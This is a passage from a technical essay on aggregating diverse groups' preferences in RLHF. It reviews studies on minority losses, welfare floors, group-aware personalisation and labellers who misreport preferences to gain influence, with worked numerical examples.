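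The same paper reports that PRISM's participants gave an average rating of 81.7 to the responses they chose to continue with and 54.1 to the others. This gap is a reason to collect ratings for every response, because an audit that covered only the chosen ones would make the model look much better than it is.

**Ratings or win rates.** Many studies report a win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the baseline's. A win rate can rise while utility falls. Suppose the new answers are 0.1 points better on nine prompts out of ten and 3 points worse on the tenth. A judge who always picks the better answer would give the new model a win rate of 90%, but average utility would fall by 0.21 points. Ratings can reveal this drop. People use rating scales differently, but asking the same person to rate both answers at least cancels out a general habit of rating high or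 low.

Small groups need their own confidence intervals, whose width depends more on the number of members than on the total number of ratings. Suppose the true change varies between members with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measured difference varies around the member's own average with a standard deviation of 2. With 15 members and 40 prompts each, the 95% margin is about ±0.53. With 150 members and four prompts each, it is about ±0.23 for the same 600 ratings. If an audit covers 20 groups and nothing has changed for any of them, on average one 95% interval will exclude zero by chance, so a surprising loss in a single group is worth rechecking with new members.

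**Spread within groups.** The earlier example with two regions shows why averages aren't enough. If the policy always gives A, the audit looks like this.

| Group | Average change from the reference policy | Members who lose | Average change for those members |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | +1.03 | 10% | −1.67 |
| South | +0.43 | 30% | −1.67 |

Measuring the spread takes many ratings from each person. With only a few, noise would make about half of the members whose utility hadn't changed look like losers. A developer with a limited budget therefore has to balance surveying more members, which makes the averages more accurate, against collecting more ratings from each member, which makes the spread easier to measure.

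### The MaxMin-RLHF experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues compared trained models with the untrained one separately for a majority and a minority, using GPT-4 to simulate the labellers.

The pooled reward model became less accurate for the minority as the majority supplied more of the labels. The table also shows its accuracy at intermediate ratios of majority to minority labels.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
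|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the damage occurs by 2:1, where the model already predicts the minority's choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss would. A developer could easily miss this, because if the test data had the same mix of people as the training data, overall accuracy would be 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1. Chakraborty and colleagues give the two groups equal weight, so their overall accuracy falls from 69% at 1:1 to 57% at 10:1.

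Tests of trained policies matter more than accuracy because accuracy doesn't measure group utility. Chakraborty and colleagues trained versions of Tulu2-7B on three datasets, each with a different pair of opposed preferences. On 50 prompts from a standard evaluation set, GPT-4 judged by each group's preferences whether the trained model's answer was better than the original model's. The table gives the trained model's win rates in percent, majority first. For max-min and the 1:1 ratio, the rates follow the order of the columns, not group size.

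| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 55.85 / 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 / 44.00 | 55.55 / 51.72 | 55.56 / 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 / 48.00 | 52.14 / 49.40 | 58.06 / 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 / 45.08 | 53.96 / 45.98 | 56.00 / 45.00 |
| Max-min | 57.50 / 60.00 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 57.78 / 55.56 |

At a 10:1 majority-to-minority ratio, the majority's simulated judge preferred the trained model on all three datasets, and the minority's judge preferred the untrained model. Taken at face value, these preferences mean that pooled RLHF made the model worse for the minority.

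Under max-min, every group's win rate is above 50%. It is also higher than under pooled training at 10:1 for both groups on all three datasets, so by these figures max-min is a Pareto improvement over that policy. That comparison probably overstates max-min's advantage, because Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting the separate reward models to an even split of users, which would make the 1:1 row the fair comparison. Max-min's win rates are still higher than those in the 1:1 row in all six cases, by 0.8 to 8 points.

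The GPT-2 experiments provide less evidence of a loss. The long reviews produced after pooled training serve the minority worse than its own best policy would, but they may have been no longer than the reviews produced before training.

### What 50 prompts can show

With 50 independent judgements and a true win rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about ±14 points. The minority's 45.08% on the first dataset is compatible with a true win rate of about 31% to 59%. A loss would be statistically significant only if the trained model won on 17 or fewer of the 50 prompts (34%). If it won 45% of the time, the developer would need about 385 prompts to rule out an even split.

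Some of the figures, including 45.08%, can't come from 50 single judgements, so the number of judgements must have been different. Judging the same answers again makes the result for those 50 prompts more precise, but gives little evidence of how the models would do on other prompts.

Combining the datasets helps only a little. The minority's nine win rates under the unequal ratios average 47.2%, with a margin of ±4.6 points even if we treat all 450 judgements as independent. That range includes 50%. The majority's average is 8.2 points higher, with a margin of ±6.5, so the evidence that the groups gained unequally is stronger than the evidence that the minority lost. Both margins are too narrow, because the same 50 prompts appear in every test.

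The minority's win rate is below the majority's in all nine cases in the table, and below 50% in eight of them. This consistency is more convincing than any single number. But GPT-4 both simulated the labellers and judged the results, so even a much larger test of this kind would show only what happens to groups that GPT-4 simulates. Real minorities may have weaker or less consistent preferences than a group defined by an instruction in a prompt.

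### Models trained on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 participants from the US and Germany, who each rated five responses on five qualities. All the prompts concerned gender. Everyone rated items from the same set of 1,761 prompts and responses, so differences between groups can't come from asking them different questions.

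In the paper's regression, men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated this with seven language models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

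| Comparison | Quality | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings, compared with men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Trained on liberals' ratings, compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| Trained on White participants' ratings, compared with Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

These differences are statistically significant but small, at about 3 to 5 percentage points. They show that the choice of raters changes how a model behaves, but not who is better off, because the groups never judged the trained models. Black participants rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, so they might also have been happy with answers that GPT-4o-mini scored lower. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but they may not have agreed equally well with each group's.

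The study provides better evidence about disagreement within groups. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. With this much disagreement, a model that suits a group on average could easily suit many of its members poorly.

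Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model, while training on the majority's verdict for each response reduced it by 0.158. The number of labels can't fully explain this difference, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response, and it reduced toxicity by 0.229. These results are a reason not to discard minority ratings, but one judge's toxicity scores don't measure the minority's welfare.

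### Unequal accuracy with groups of equal size

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups. One group preferred concise answers, one preferred detailed answers, and one preferred technical and formal answers. The raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The researchers compared a pooled reward model with separate models for three clusters that an algorithm found from the raters' choices.

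| Group, as named in the paper | Pooled accuracy | Separate models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0, "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1, "majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2, "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |

Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets the majority dominate. But each group had 20 raters, who each judged a similar number of prompts, so no group supplied many more ratings than another. The pooled model may instead have learned a compromise that happened to be closer to one group's preferences, as can happen with a Borda count.

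Chance may also explain much of the difference. The test set had a quarter of the raters, which gave roughly 80 comparisons per group, so the pooled model's accuracy for each group has a margin of error of about ±11 points. The model's overall accuracy was 46.9%, no better than guessing, so it may have learned very little.

Separate models were more accurate than the pooled model for all three groups, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The group with the highest accuracy under pooling had the lowest with separate models. A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that any group is better off, because a developer could also narrow it by making the model worse for the best-served group. Gopinadh and colleagues trained no policy, so their results can't show whether any group would lose utility compared with a reference policy.

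### How the choice of raters affects other people

PRISM allows a more direct test of welfare, because real people rated the responses. Kirk and colleagues used it to study what happens when a small panel chooses a language model for everyone. They drew panels at random from the representative US and UK samples and had each panel choose the model it rated highest on average, out of the 21 in the dataset. They then measured how well that model suited the whole population and particular groups within it, using the average rating people gave the model and how often they rated its response highest of those they saw.

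Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model with low average welfare, and panels drawn from one group tended to choose models that were worse for people outside that group.

In the US, all-white panels did better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, in the sense that they were at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare. A developer who looked only at average welfare would therefore prefer them, even though non-white people were worse off. This is possible because white people are the majority, so an all-white panel can identify the majority's favourite more reliably, and the majority's gain can outweigh everyone else's loss in the average.

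The size of this effect is uncertain for two reasons. The rebalanced US sample has only 230 people, so the non-white group is small. The panels also seem to be drawn from the same people whose welfare Kirk and colleagues then measured. If so, non-white members of a representative panel helped choose the model and also judged the result, which would exaggerate the advantage of including them. An audit could avoid this by measuring welfare among people who were not on the panel.

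No panel could have satisfied everyone. People usually saw four responses, and even the US sample's most popular model was their top choice only 45% of the time when its response was among them.

Kirk and colleagues compared existing models without training any, so non-white people's loss is relative to the choice of a representative panel, not to a reference policy. The table sorts the evidence by baseline. It also includes the fall in one country's score in Srewa and colleagues' federated experiments and the individual losses Wojtowicz and colleagues found in Community Alignment.

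| Evidence | Source of the judgements | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues, win rates at 10:1 | GPT-4 | Reference policy | Minority loses, but within the margin of error |
| Srewa and colleagues, plain averaging | Network trained on survey answers | Reference policy | Lowest country score falls |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Preferences fitted to people's choices | Random choice | Some individuals lose |
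| Kirk and colleagues | People's ratings | Model chosen by a representative panel | Non-white people lose under all-white panels |
| Brodkey and colleagues | People's ratings | Group's own best fixed policy | Shortfall smaller than under Nash learning |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | Simulated raters | Pooled reward model | All groups gain accuracy, by unequal amounts |
| Ali and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Model trained on another group's ratings | Behaviour differs, welfare unknown |

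Only the first two results show a loss against the reference policy, and in both cases a model supplied the judgements. A fairly simple test for such a loss among real people would have members of a minority rate the same model's answers to several hundred prompts before and after RLHF, without knowing which version wrote each answer.

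## Guaranteeing each group a minimum

An audit can reveal a group's loss only after training, but a developer can rule it out beforehand by setting a welfare floor, a minimum utility that the trained policy must give the group. The developer then trains for the highest weighted sum of utilities among the policies that meet every floor.

In the A/B/C example, the obvious minimum for each group is 1.67, its utility before training. Always giving A leaves group 2 below this minimum, so the policy must sometimes give B. If it gives A with probability a and B otherwise, group 1 gets 2 + a and group 2 gets 2 − 2a. The population average rises with a, so the best policy uses the largest a that keeps group 2 at 1.67 or above, which is 1/6. The groups then get 2.17 and 1.67, and the population average is 2.07, compared with 2.4 for always giving A.

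Floors set at the level each group gets from the reference policy can always be met, because the reference policy meets them. This holds even if the reward models are wrong, as long as the developer uses the same models to set the floors and to check them. Higher floors may be impossible to meet together. In the example, no policy gives both groups more than 2.

### The impact vector

In the example, a policy is three probabilities, and each group's utility is a weighted sum of them. But a language model has billions of parameters, and utility is a complicated function of them. To avoid this complexity, Wojtowicz and colleagues assume linear utilities, of the same form as Park and colleagues' rewards. A response's utility to person n is a sum of its features, such as detail and warmth, weighted with the person's weights θ_n.

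Their model chooses between two responses to each query. Let α be the first response's features minus the second's, and let p be the probability that the model picks the first. Compared with a coin toss between the two responses, person n gains (p − ½) · (θ_n · α). Averaged over all queries, this is

U_n = θ_n · ψ, where ψ is the average of (p − ½) · α.

The vector ψ is the model's impact. Suppose there is one query, and the first response has 2 more units of detail and 1 less unit of warmth than the second. If the model picks the first response 80% of the time, the impact is 0.3 × (2, −1), or (0.6, −0.3). Someone who gives each feature a weight of 1 gains 0.3, while someone who cares only about warmth, with a weight of 2, loses 0.6.

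Two models with the same impact give every person the same utility, even if the models differ internally. The achievable impacts form a convex set so, as in the A/B/C example, the problem is simply to maximise a weighted sum subject to a minimum for each person or group. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that each impact in the interior of this set corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's weights on the features that matter. A developer could therefore first choose how to divide utility between people, then work out which model produces that division.

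### A floor acts as extra weight

Wojtowicz and colleagues call this approach harm-bounded alignment. Their main result about it is that the best policy under the floors also maximises an ordinary weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people whose floors are binding. A person's floor is binding if, without it, the best policy would leave them below it.

To see why, let V(f) be the highest weighted average that any policy can reach while giving group 2 at least f. Following one policy half the time and another policy the other half gives the midpoint of their utilities, so V is a concave curve and never rises above a line that touches it. Suppose the line touching it at the floor b has slope −η. Then every policy, with weighted average W and group 2 utility u₂, satisfies

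W ≤ V(u₂) ≤ V(b) − η · (u₂ − b).

Moving the terms with u₂ to the left gives W + η · u₂ ≤ V(b) + η · b. The best policy under a binding floor has W = V(b) and u₂ = b, so it reaches this limit. It therefore maximizes W + η · u₂, which is the original weighted sum with group 2's weight raised by η.

In the example, V(f) = 2.4 − 0.2f for floors between 0 and 2, so η is 0.2. Group 2's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4, while group 1's stays at 0.8. η is also the rate at which raising the floor lowers the population average, so raising the floor by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.02. In the table, group 1's floor is fixed at 1.67 and group 2's varies.

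| Group 2's floor | Best policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Group 2's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always A | 3.00 | 0.00 | 2.40 | 0.2 |
| 1.00 | 50% A, 50% B | 2.50 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.4 |
| 1.67 | 17% A, 83% B | 2.17 | 1.67 | 2.07 | 0.4 |
| 2.00 | Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 2.10 | 90% B, 10% C | 1.80 | 2.10 | 1.86 | 1.6 |
| Above 2.17 | None exists | – | – | – | – |

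Above a floor of 2, the loss per additional point jumps from 0.2 to 1.4, because the only way to help group 2 further is to replace B with C. A developer who checks η before setting the floors can see where raising them starts to cause large losses.

Floors of 1.00 and 1.67 lead to the same weight but different policies, so the weight alone doesn't determine the policy. With weights of 0.8 and 0.4, A and B tie at 2.4, so always giving A also maximises the weighted sum, even though it leaves group 2 with nothing. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that a developer can implement the floors as ordinary weighted-sum maximisation, but in this example that is true only if something selects the right policy for the floor from among those that tie.

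Adding a KL penalty makes the group weights determine a single mix. With β = 0.1, a weight of about 0.48 for group 2 gives the mix of 17% A and 83% B. With β = 1, group 2 needs a weight of about 0.72, and the policy gives A 27% of the time, B 51% and C 21%. The groups' utilities are then 1.85 and 1.67.

### Finding the weight from comparisons

Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study this version with a KL penalty. They maximise a target population's utility subject to a minimum for a protected group, and estimate separate rewards for the two from comparisons of the reference policy's responses. For any given η, the best policy follows the same exponential formula as in ordinary RLHF, so the developer only has to find η. As with max-min, this is a dual problem:

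minimise over η ≥ 0: β · log E_ref[ e^((r_w + η · r₂)/β) ] − η · b.

Here r_w is the weighted reward without the floor, and r₂ is group 2's reward. The slope of this function is group 2's utility under the resulting policy minus the floor b, so the developer raises η until group 2's predicted utility reaches b.

The reward model's predictions may be wrong. Suppose group 2's reward model overrates B by 1 point, so that B looks as good as C. Group 2's predicted utility under the reference policy is then 2, and the developer sets the floor there. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives A a third of the time and B the rest. Group 2's predicted utility is still 2, but its true utility has fallen from 1.67 under the reference policy to 1.33.

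Latham and Moharrami prove high-probability bounds on how far such errors can make a policy fall short of a floor. A developer could use such a bound to add a safety margin to the floor. In the example, raising the floor by 0.5 would have prevented the loss. But if the reward model had been right, the same margin would have cut the population average from 2.07 to 1.77. If both groups needed a margin of 0.5, no policy could meet both floors. Small groups most need a floor, but their reward models tend to be the least accurate, so they tend to need larger margins, which lower the average more.

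### How high to set the floor

A floor at the reference level prevents harm but doesn't give a group any of the benefits. In the example, group 2 gets what it had before training, and group 1 gets the entire improvement. The Nash bargaining solution, which starts from the same reference policy, gave group 2 an extra 0.20.

The floor is also lower for a group that the reference policy already neglects. With the earlier reference policy that favours A, group 2's floor would be only 1.0, and the best policy would give A half the time.

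Wojtowicz and colleagues list other possible floors. One limits each person's loss to a set fraction of the most they could gain. Another sets everyone's floor at the highest minimum that any policy can achieve, which gives a max-min policy where no one could gain without someone else losing. This breaks the earlier tie between utilities of (2, 2) and (2, 5) in favour of (2, 5).

A softer rule allows some personal loss in return for a public gain. It uses a number γ between 0 and 1 for how public-spirited people are, and requires that

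(1 − γ) · personal loss ≤ γ · gain in the weighted average.

With γ = 0, nobody is allowed to lose compared with the reference point. With γ = 0.5 in the A/B/C example, the policy gives A 42% of the time. Group 2 loses 0.5 compared with the reference policy, and the population average rises by 0.5. Always giving A would require a γ of at least 0.69. I'd be wary of a developer who picks γ on behalf of the people who lose, although a survey could show what trade they would accept.

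A floor for a group applies only to the group's average, so individual members can still fall below it. In the earlier example with two regions, always giving A keeps both regional averages above 1.67, so the floors change nothing for the people who like C best. Wojtowicz and colleagues mostly use a floor for each individual, which would protect these people.

### The test on 2,387 annotators

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested individual floors on the Community Alignment dataset, using the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 choices each. They represented each response by 15 features and fitted a set of weights to each annotator's choices. They calculated each person's utility under several policies, treating the dataset's prompts and response pairs as the queries the model would face.

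The policy with the highest average utility, pooled RLHF, and a strategyproof rule (one that gives nobody a reason to misreport) each left some people worse off than a coin toss would. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average utility dropped, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. If one of them left the dataset, everyone else would gain.

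The few people who appear to hold everyone else back may be a real minority with unusual values, or the researchers may have estimated their preferences badly. The researchers had about 57 comparisons per person, and the fitted weights predicted 74.5% of held-out choices.

To check their estimates of how much each person's participation helps or harms every other person, Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's choices into two random halves and made the estimates separately from each half. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. The researchers also tried a more flexible utility model with squared features, and people's welfare under this model had a correlation of 0.79 with their welfare under the original. Someone just above the floor under one model could therefore be below it under the other. Floors for groups would be less sensitive to this noise because errors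 about individual members partly cancel.

Another limit is that a floor of zero in this test only means doing no worse than a coin toss between two responses. If the reference policy already did better than that for someone, training could leave that person much worse off but still above the floor. The same method works with a higher floor, set at what the reference policy gives each person.

The guarantee also depends on knowing which questions people will ask. Suppose a new policy gives a group 0.5 points more than the reference policy on ordinary questions and 1.5 points less on contested ones. If a quarter of the questions are contested, the group breaks even, which meets a floor set at the reference level. If the share rises to a third, say before an election, the group loses 0.17 points on average even though the model hasn't changed.

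Wojtowicz and colleagues trained no language model. They point out that their guarantees are exact only when the developer keeps the model's internal representation fixed and trains just a linear layer on top. Ordinary RLHF also changes the representation, which makes the guarantees approximate. The test therefore shows that the losses occur in the fitted preferences and that floors remove them in theory, with a trade-off. A developer would still have to audit the trained model.

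### Serving different groups differently

A guaranteed minimum limits how much one group loses to another when all groups share a policy. If the user's group is known, the system can give each group the response it prefers, so it may not have to make any group lose.

Separate policies are easy to train when each person belongs to one group. With overlapping groups, a woman over 45 belongs to at least two, but she can get only one answer. A separate policy for every combination of groups would spread the data too thinly, as with separate reward models. Brodkey and colleagues propose Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), which trains a single policy that depends on the user's whole list of groups. It works on one prompt with a fixed set of responses:

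1. Give each group a "specialist" policy, which starts out equal to the reference policy, and give all specialists equal weight.
2. When a user arrives, mix the specialists of all the groups she belongs to.
3. Show her a response drawn from this mixture and another picked at random, and record which she prefers.
4. For each of her groups, move the specialist towards the response she chose, within a KL limit. Raise the specialist's weight if it favoured that response more than the mixture did, and lower it if it favoured it less.
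5. After the last user, average the mixtures from all rounds to get the final policy.

The resulting guarantee covers all groups at once. Take any fixed policy within the KL limit and let it compete with GLHF's policy for the preference of a random member of group k. Its chance of winning minus its chance of losing is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

ε_k = 8 · √(R · H / (T · p_k)) + 8 · R · H / (T · p_k).

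T is the number of comparisons, one per user, and p_k is the group's share of the population. With m responses, R is m − 1, or m(m − 1)/2 if both responses in step 3 are random. H is the KL limit plus terms that grow with the logarithm of the number of groups and of 1/δ. Adding groups therefore requires few extra comparisons, but a group that is ten times smaller needs about ten times as many comparisons in total.

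The constants are large. With four responses, six groups, a KL limit of 0.5 and δ = 5%, a group with 20% of the population has an ε of about 0.32 after 100,000 comparisons on a single prompt, and about 0.10 after a million on that prompt. An ε of 0.10 means a rival policy could still win 55% to 45%.

As the number of comparisons grows, each group's distortion falls to at most the best possible bound for a whole population, described earlier. At κ = 2, every group then gets at least 76% of what its own best fixed policy would give it. The bound is much better for groups whose members agree. If nearly all members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. The guarantee covers the population as a whole only if the developer includes "everyone" as one of the groups.

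### The coffee study

In the coffee test mentioned earlier, Brodkey and colleagues used ratings from 3,369 people to compare GLHF with Nash learning. The test had one group containing everyone and five overlapping groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas. The table gives the average distortion of the worst-off group.

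| Policy | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Reference policy (equal chances) | 1.12 | 1.74 |

GLHF with everyone in one group does almost as badly as Nash learning, so most of the improvement comes from knowing people's groups.

The last row matters for floors because it shows that the worst-off group did better under the reference policy, which picks a coffee at random, than under either policy that treated everyone alike. Those two policies raised the population's average utility above the reference level but left several groups below it. These losses were measured with real people's ratings, although the ratings are of coffee. The reference policy does much worse on the answers, partly because two of the six are factually wrong.

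These results go well beyond what the theory guarantees. With about 3,000 comparisons, the formula for ε gives more than 1 for the over-45s. No policy can win by more than 100%, so this bound rules out nothing. The main tests also used noiseless comparisons, for which the distortion bound is infinite. The researchers chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the population's, so the gain from knowing a person's group would probably be smaller for groups chosen without regard to taste.

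### Can a group still end up below its reference level?

Under GLHF's guarantee, a group can still end up worse off than under the reference policy. The guarantee compares a group's utility with what the group's own best fixed policy would give it, and allows a gap between the two. If the reference policy already gives a group 90% of that best utility, a guarantee of 76% allows the group's utility to fall.

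GLHF doesn't guarantee a group the average utility it would get from the reference policy. The reference policy is always within the KL limit, so it can't beat GLHF by more than ε, but this comparison counts how often members prefer each policy and takes little account of how much they care. Suppose 80% of a group's members value response X at 0.1 and Y at 0, and the other 20% value X at 0 and Y at 1. With κ = 10, X wins 58% of the comparisons, so with enough data and no effective KL limit, GLHF nearly always gives X. The group's average utility is then 0.08. A reference policy that gave X and Y equally often would have provided 0.14.

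Something similar happened in the coffee study. In the main test, GLHF did better than the reference policy for every group on average. But in a version with random pairs and very noisy choices (κ = 0.5), the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.125 under GLHF and 1.122 under the reference policy, so in at least some runs a group did worse under GLHF than it would have with a random coffee.

A developer could combine personalisation with floors, but the two need different data. Personalising with GLHF requires one comparison per user and a list of the user's groups, while setting a floor requires an estimate of how much each group values each response, on a scale that shows whether a loss on one prompt outweighs a gain on another.

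### Personalisation or a shared answer

The case for personalisation is strong when an answer affects only the person who asked. In the A/B/C example, personalisation gives both groups 3, while the policy with reference-level floors gives them 2.17 and 1.67. No shared policy can give both groups 3, whatever weights or welfare function it uses.

It also favours keeping a variety of responses available. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares training on one fixed weighting with keeping a wider menu and choosing after the user's objective is known. Suppose the system draws four responses and shows a group 2 member the one she would like best. If it draws them from the reference policy, C is among them 80% of the time. After training on the weighted sum with β = 1, this falls to 31%, and with β = 0.1 C almost never appears. The paper itself uses an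 idealised system that always finds the best response for a known objective, so its comparison shows the most that a menu could offer.

In practice, the system may not know which group a user belongs to. If it mistakes a group 2 member for a group 1 member with probability e, she gets 3(1 − e) on average. This is more than the 2 she would get if the system always chose B, as long as e is below one third, so even a fairly crude guess can serve her better than a compromise. But the error rate has to be low for each group separately. A system that assumed everyone belonged to group 1 would be right 80% of the time but leave group 2 with nothing.

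Even with correct labels, GLHF treats two people with the same list of groups identically, so a woman over 45 with unusual tastes gets the coffee that other women over 45 like. GLHF also needs to know a user's groups every time it answers, whereas PAFO needs them only during training. Some users would rather not tell a chatbot their age or religion, and others would object to getting a different answer because of it. Asking people what kind of answer they want would often be simpler.

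Some decisions have only one outcome, which people must share even if they disagree. Besides chatbot responses, Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney and where donated food should go, both decisions of this kind. A summary for a whole committee must be shared too, as must a rule about which requests a chatbot refuses because the answer could hurt someone else. Questions of fact also call for a common answer, as noted earlier.

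Most chatbots will face both kinds of question, so a developer could personalise where possible and set floors for the questions where groups have to share an answer. The floors should then apply to the shared questions separately. Suppose 70% of questions are personal and group 2 gets 3 on each of them, while the policy always gives A on the shared ones. Group 2's overall average is 2.1, which is above a floor of 1.67 even though the group gets 0 on every shared question.

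## When labellers misreport to gain influence

Every method so far assumes that people report what they want. But a group that knows how the developer combines rewards can often get a policy it prefers by misreporting. In the A/B/C example, the weighted sum always gives A, and group 2's true utility is 0. If group 2 overstates its rewards threefold, the policy switches to B, which raises group 2's true utility to 2 and lowers the population average from 2.4 to 2.0. If it overstates them ninefold, the policy always gives C and the average falls to 0.6.

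Labellers can misreport in this way without stating a number. Rewards trained on comparisons grow as choices become more consistent, so members of group 2 only have to choose more consistently than their true preferences imply. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines honesty by probabilities, calling a labeller honest if she picks each response as often as her true preferences imply.

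### A different lie for each rule

The misreport that benefits a group most depends on the welfare function. The table shows one for each of three welfare functions, without a KL penalty. Group 2's true values for A, B and C are 0, 2 and 3, and group 1 reports honestly.

| Rule | Group 2 reports | Group 1's true utility | Group 2's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0, 6, 9 | 3.00 → 2.00 | 0.00 → 2.00 |
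| Max-min | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 2.00 → 0.19 | 2.00 → 2.90 |
| Nash product from the reference policy | 0, 1.2, 3 | 2.07 → 1.76 | 1.87 → 2.12 |

Under max-min, a group benefits from seeming hard to please, which group 2's members can do by answering almost at random. Centring the rewards on the reference policy first would limit group 2 to 2.16. The Nash product measured from the reference policy ignores the scale of a group's rewards, so a group gains nothing by exaggerating them all by the same factor. Group 2 can still gain by understating how much it likes the compromise.

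An adaptive rule also gives groups a reason to appear badly served. In APPA, the federated method described earlier, each group calculates its own rewards and sends them to the developer. Suppose two groups have a true running average of 0.7, and one halves every reward it reports. Its weight rises from 50% to 97%. Halving the rewards also halves the gaps between its rewards for different answers, but in a weighted sum the group would still have 16 times the other group's influence.

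Labellers can misreport their group as well as their preferences. Suppose the developer gives the two groups equal weight, so that B wins, and recruits 80 labellers from group 1 and 20 from group 2. If 20 members of group 1 claim to belong to group 2, half of the labellers counted as group 2 prefer A. Group 2's reward model then scores B only 0.3 points above A, which is too little to offset group 1's 1-point preference for A, so A wins. The developer could prevent this by checking membership if the groups were countries, but checking would be difficult or intrusive if they were religions.

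Kleine Buening and colleagues examined the method that Zhong and colleagues use to train one policy for several parties. They show that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller can reduce welfare from nearly the highest possible level to nearly zero by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody. For instance, if the answer the labeller wants is the only one with bullet points, he can claim to strongly prefer bullet points.

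Group 1 can exaggerate too. The table shows group 2's true utility under the weighted sum with β = 1.

| | Group 1 honest | Group 1 triples its rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Group 2 honest | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Group 2 triples its rewards | 1.52 | 0.47 |

Group 2 does better by exaggerating, whether or not group 1 does the same. But if both exaggerate, group 2 gets less than half of what it would get if both were honest, because tripling all the rewards makes the KL penalty a third as strong relative to them. The majority gains from the weaker penalty, so a minority can't count on exaggeration to protect it.

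### Limiting the scale of the reports

The obvious defence is to fix the scale of each group's rewards, so that a group can't gain influence by multiplying them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study a platform that fine-tunes one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialisations. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The rewards can't be negative, and either their sum or their maximum must be 1. The platform maximises the sum of the groups' utilities, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

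Groups can still gain by misreporting when the scale is fixed. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group's least favourite response has a value above zero, the group can always gain by reporting a lower value for it. In a second theorem, they prove that honesty is also suboptimal for groups whose lowest value is already zero, under a condition that they argue is very likely to hold.

Fixing the range of rewards reduces what a group can gain by lying, at least in the A/B/C example. With β = 1 and rewards that must run from 0 to 3, group 2's best lie is to claim that it likes B as much as C. This raises its utility from 1.00 to 1.08, whereas tripling all its rewards, which the fixed range rules out, would have raised it to 1.52. But the fixed range also prevents a group that really cares more from expressing it, as the earlier discussion of scales showed.

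A group can also exaggerate its size. In the example, if group 2 has 20 members but claims 41, its weight rises to just over a third, which is enough for B to win when there is no KL penalty. A platform would have to verify group sizes or penalize groups for inflating them.

### Charging groups for their effect on others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard tool from auction theory, charges each participant for the loss their participation causes everyone else. In the A/B/C example, group 1's weighted utility is 2.4 under A, 1.6 under B and 0 under C. If group 2's report changes the outcome from A to B, group 2 pays the 0.8 that group 1 loses.

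| Group 2 reports | Response | Group 2's weighted utility | Group 2's payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its true values | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three times its true values | B | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Nine times its true values | C | 0.6 | 2.4 | −1.8 |

A group no longer gains by exaggerating, because if it changes the outcome it must pay for the utility the others lose. But group 2 still gets nothing when the groups report honestly. Group 1 pays 0.6, the weighted utility that group 2 loses by not getting C. The developer can't simply give group 2 this money as compensation, because the payment depends on group 2's own report, so group 2 would again have a reason to exaggerate.

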